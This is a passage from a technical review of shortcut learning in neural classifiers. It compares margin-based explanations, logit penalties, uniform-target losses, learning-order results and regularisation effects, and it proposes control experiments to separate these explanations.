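*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the success of the same penalty differently. The paper studies a linear model with 300 inputs. One is a core feature that always equals the label, y = ±1. Another is the shortcut, 10z, where z equals y 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise.

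After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut z equalled the label y only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the two matched and about 30% of those where they did not. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

When many solutions fit the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear model towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to provide that margin. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, and its squared weight is a hundredth of the core feature's. The shortcut gives the wrong label for about 100 training examples, but the model can memorise them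 from their noise.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier than the core feature does when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) for n training examples, once n is large enough. The classifier then does worse than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

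In this example, a branch that shrank the shortcut from ten times the core feature's size to the same size would make it no easier to use than the core feature, without removing any information.

### Uniform margins and uniform outputs

Puli and colleagues recommend losses that encourage a uniform margin, meaning the same logit in favour of the true class on every example. They prove that if a linear model with fewer weights than examples achieves this exactly in their setting, it uses only the core feature. In the cow example, if the main head gives shape a weight v and background a weight w, the margin is v + w for cows on grass and v − w for cows on sand, so the margins are equal only if w is zero. But if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background alone could also produce uniform margins, so this approach needs some exceptions in the training data.

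The four losses tested all fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. One is the squared-logit penalty of spectral decoupling. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with settings chosen using group labels on the validation data, then using class labels only. "Just Train Twice" is an existing method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified.

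| Training | Celebrity hair colour | Waterbirds | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Squared-logit penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Range of the other three losses | 79.4–82.8 / 70.8–76.7 | 75.9–78.6 / 74.5–77.9 | 67.8–69.6 / 65.6–66.8 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, although each result is an average of only two runs. None of the losses has a spurious branch or uses attribute labels during training.

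Tuning also improved ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 for both ordinary examples and exceptions. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and high weight decay made training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. An adversarial branch also disturbs training, as Grand and Belinkov found with their question-only head, so it could limit margins unintentionally.

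A uniform margin differs from the uniform output that a spurious branch is trained to produce. A model with a uniform margin of 1.63 gives the correct class a probability of 0.84 for every cow and camel, while a branch with a uniform output gives both classes a probability of 0.5. The uniform target does not directly limit the main head's logits, so the main head can still assign 99.9% probability to its answers when the branch's output is uniform.

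The uniform-target loss is a form of margin control when it acts on the main output for ordinary inputs. For two classes, when the margin m is near 0, the loss is approximately log 2 + m²/8, which is a squared-logit penalty plus a constant. If it is added to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1, the total is lowest at a probability of about 0.95 for the true class, or a margin of 3.04. The masked-input methods apply the target to the main head only when the core feature is missing, so they limit confidence on complete inputs only if the effect carries over.

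### Whether margins are the whole cause

Puli and colleagues argue that gradient starvation cannot explain their linear example because the data violate an assumption of the earlier proof. The squared-logit penalty still works on that example, as their uniform-margin theorem would suggest.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the only cause either. They studied linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with random variation within each cluster. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, squared-error training gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

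π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose cows on grass make up 45% of the data and cows on sand 5%. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common cluster dominates. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83.

Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong logit penalty gives the same relative weights as squared error. A strong penalty keeps every margin m close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line with a slope of −½. Adding the penalty, (λ/2)m², to this line gives a squared error with the same target margin, 1/(2λ), for every example. The decision boundary can therefore still favour the common clusters, even though the margins are small.

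This is compatible with the uniform-margin theorem. In Puli and colleagues' example, the core feature has exactly the same value for every member of a class, so a model can make all margins equal. Lim and colleagues assume variation in every direction, which makes exact equality impossible. In that case, the squared-error solution favours the features of the largest clusters. Real photographs of cows vary a lot, so limiting confidence would probably reduce reliance on grass without ending it.

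### The shortcut that grows first

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that learning a shortcut early can block a harder core feature. The core feature, like the animal's shape in the feature-sieve example, is whether two inputs have the same sign, and it determines the label. A third input is the shortcut, which usually equals the label, and the remaining inputs are noise. They trained a two-layer network by ordinary gradient descent, with a new batch of data at each step.

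In the first phase, the weights for the shortcut and the core feature both grow exponentially. But the shortcut has a head start because the initial push on its weights is roughly √d times as large, where d is the number of inputs. The network soon predicts the label from the shortcut alone.

In the second phase, the margins on common examples become large and the shortcut's growth slows. The core feature's growth slows much more, because its gradient shrinks exponentially as those margins increase. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on common examples and 0% on rare ones, even though a network could learn the core feature from a similar number of examples if the shortcut were absent.

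The second part of the proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of rare examples shrinks faster than 1/log d. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the shortcut's weights grew at first and then shrank. Around step 500, several neurons began to learn the core feature, and the network could then classify both groups correctly even though other neurons kept the shortcut.

In an idealised calculation for a single neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is now the share of rare examples. If its weight starts at 0.01, the core feature takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut when 1% of examples are rare as when 10% are. The calculation ignores the core feature's own effect on the margins.

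If a uniform-target loss could delay the shortcut during the first phase, the common examples would keep producing a useful gradient and the core feature would have more time to grow. Switching off the loss later might then do little harm. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof does not establish this, because it does not cover a uniform target or any other way of delaying the shortcut. A short delay might also achieve nothing, since the core feature starts so far behind.

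Grand and Belinkov trained successfully with a delayed gradient reversal, and Preložnik and Špiclin with a delayed confusion loss. Their networks had time to learn the shortcut before either method took effect, so it seems unlikely that the benefit came from making the networks learn it later.

### Penalties that do not target the shortcut

If a penalty helps even when it acts on arbitrary features, shortcut removal is a less convincing explanation for its effect. Shrestha and colleagues found that random image cues worked as well as human ones on VQA-CP. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result for chest X-rays.

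The method freezes a trained encoder and looks for a small set of directions in its features that lead the model to predict the same class for images of different classes. It treats these directions as shortcuts, then retrains the final layer to classify the complete features correctly while making its predictions from the shortcut directions worse.

On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ordinary training and 75.0% with this method. Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with random directions in place of the learned ones. It still helped, but less than with learned directions and a well-chosen penalty strength. The version without any penalty did worst. The random directions had no special connection to the shortcut, so the penalty may have helped by keeping the final layer from relying too heavily on a few directions.

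Most of the 53-point gain does not depend on finding shortcuts. A simpler method that refitted the final layer on held-out data, balanced by class instead of by group, reached 72.7%. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about uniform targets, because the penalty raises the loss on the true label, much as gradient reversal does, and because the frozen encoder meant the penalty could change how the final layer used the features but not remove anything from them.

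### Penalties that strengthen the shortcut

General penalties can also do harm. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) applied L1 and L2 penalties, which add up the absolute and squared weights respectively, and related methods to a linear layer. The layer's inputs were known causes of the label, unknown causes and shortcuts. The L1 and L2 penalties covered only the weights on the unknown causes and the shortcuts, which the model could not distinguish from each other.

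Suppose the label is the sum of two unknown causes, and a shortcut equals that sum in training. A model needs two weights of 1 to use the causes, for an L1 penalty of 2, but only one weight of 1 to use the shortcut, for a penalty of 1. The L1 penalty therefore makes the model rely entirely on the shortcut.

L2 can also move weight onto a shortcut. Suppose a core feature equals the label, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both have a variance of 1. Fitting by squared error alone gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Adding 0.1 times the sum of squared weights changes these to 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated features lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. This example contradicts a proposition by Hong and colleagues that L2 cannot increase the size of a shortcut's weight. A penalty of 0.1 times the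 squared output would instead give weights of 0.91 and 0, so penalising outputs and penalising weights are not interchangeable.

In their synthetic experiments, all the methods worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. When it was correlated with unknown causes, L1, L2 and a combination of the two called EYE increased the model's reliance on it. A fourth penalty, based on each feature's estimated causal effect, still worked. But the researchers had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which in practice specified which feature to suppress.

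Strong penalties also suppressed useful features. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation words but harmed the predictions. Hong and colleagues did not test a uniform target, but it carries a similar risk when the branch can see the core feature.

### Entropy maximisation in neuro-symbolic models

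Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. The network identifies concepts in the input, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule turns them into a decision, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews "reasoning shortcuts", in which the decision is right but the concepts are wrong. For example, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops whenever it should, because either concept triggers the rule.

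One proposed remedy maximises the entropy of the concept predictions averaged over a batch, so that the network uses all the concepts. This is a weaker requirement than a uniform output on each input. It also cannot detect swapped concepts, because exchanging the names "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the entropy unchanged. Marconato and colleagues found no formal result showing that entropy maximisation reduces the number of reasoning shortcuts, and they report that it does not prevent all of them on a driving task.

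Limiting confidence on each input has more theoretical support. The review cites a proof that smoothing the concept predictions can reduce the risk of reasoning shortcuts, but smoothing rules out only shortcuts in which the network is certain of a wrong concept. A network that gives "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each is as unsure as possible between them, yet under the rule the car still has to stop. These shortcuts are errors in intermediate concepts, so the findings do not directly show what a uniform target does to a cue like grass.

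### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several experiments could show whether a uniform-target loss helps by removing the shortcut or by changing confidence and learning order. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Control | If removal explains the gain | If confidence or learning order explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform target on a branch that sees random features | Little or no gain | A similar gain |
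| Uniform target on a branch that sees only the core feature | Lower accuracy | Possibly some gain |
| Logit penalty on the main output, without a branch | A smaller gain at the same confidence | A similar gain at the same confidence |
| Loss removed midway through training | Reliance may return as the shortcut becomes readable again | The gain can last if the network has already learned the core feature |
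| Both features measured throughout training | Leakage falls along with reliance | Reliance falls while leakage remains |

If the random branch's head trains on shuffled labels, it learns to give nearly uniform outputs, so the uniform target sends almost no gradient to the encoder. A better control would train the head to predict the true labels from randomly chosen features, and adjust the loss weight until the encoder receives gradients of the same size as those from the real branch.

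The closest existing tests gave mixed results. Feng and colleagues got no benefit from maximising entropy on inputs with randomly deleted words. In MASKER's test on product reviews, a uniform target gave almost half as much gain with randomly chosen keywords as with selected ones. Both studies applied the loss to the main output, so neither tested a separate branch. The experiments on faces, colour images, question answering and graphs did not include a core-only branch.

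Researchers should tune the uniform-target loss and the logit penalty with equal effort and compare models with the same average confidence on the training data. Without that comparison, a gain from the branch could come from lower confidence alone. Pezeshki and colleagues and Puli and colleagues showed that logit penalties can improve on ordinary training, but neither group compared these penalties with a uniform target on a branch.

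Removing the loss midway would be most informative when compared with starting it late. If the loss works by changing learning order, using it only early should work much better than using it only late. Experimenters would also need to probe the encoder when they remove the loss, because a lasting gain could mean either that the encoder had discarded the shortcut or that the model had learned the core feature more strongly than the shortcut. Grand and Belinkov varied when gradient reversal started, but they did not report switching it off before the end of training.

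The last control requires probing both features, and changing each in the input, at regular intervals during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked both features' weights step by step, but without a uniform target. Tiwari and Shenoy probed both features in their sieve networks, but only after training. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures shortcut encoding and forgetting of core features separately, and researchers could apply these measures to models saved before, during and after use of the loss.
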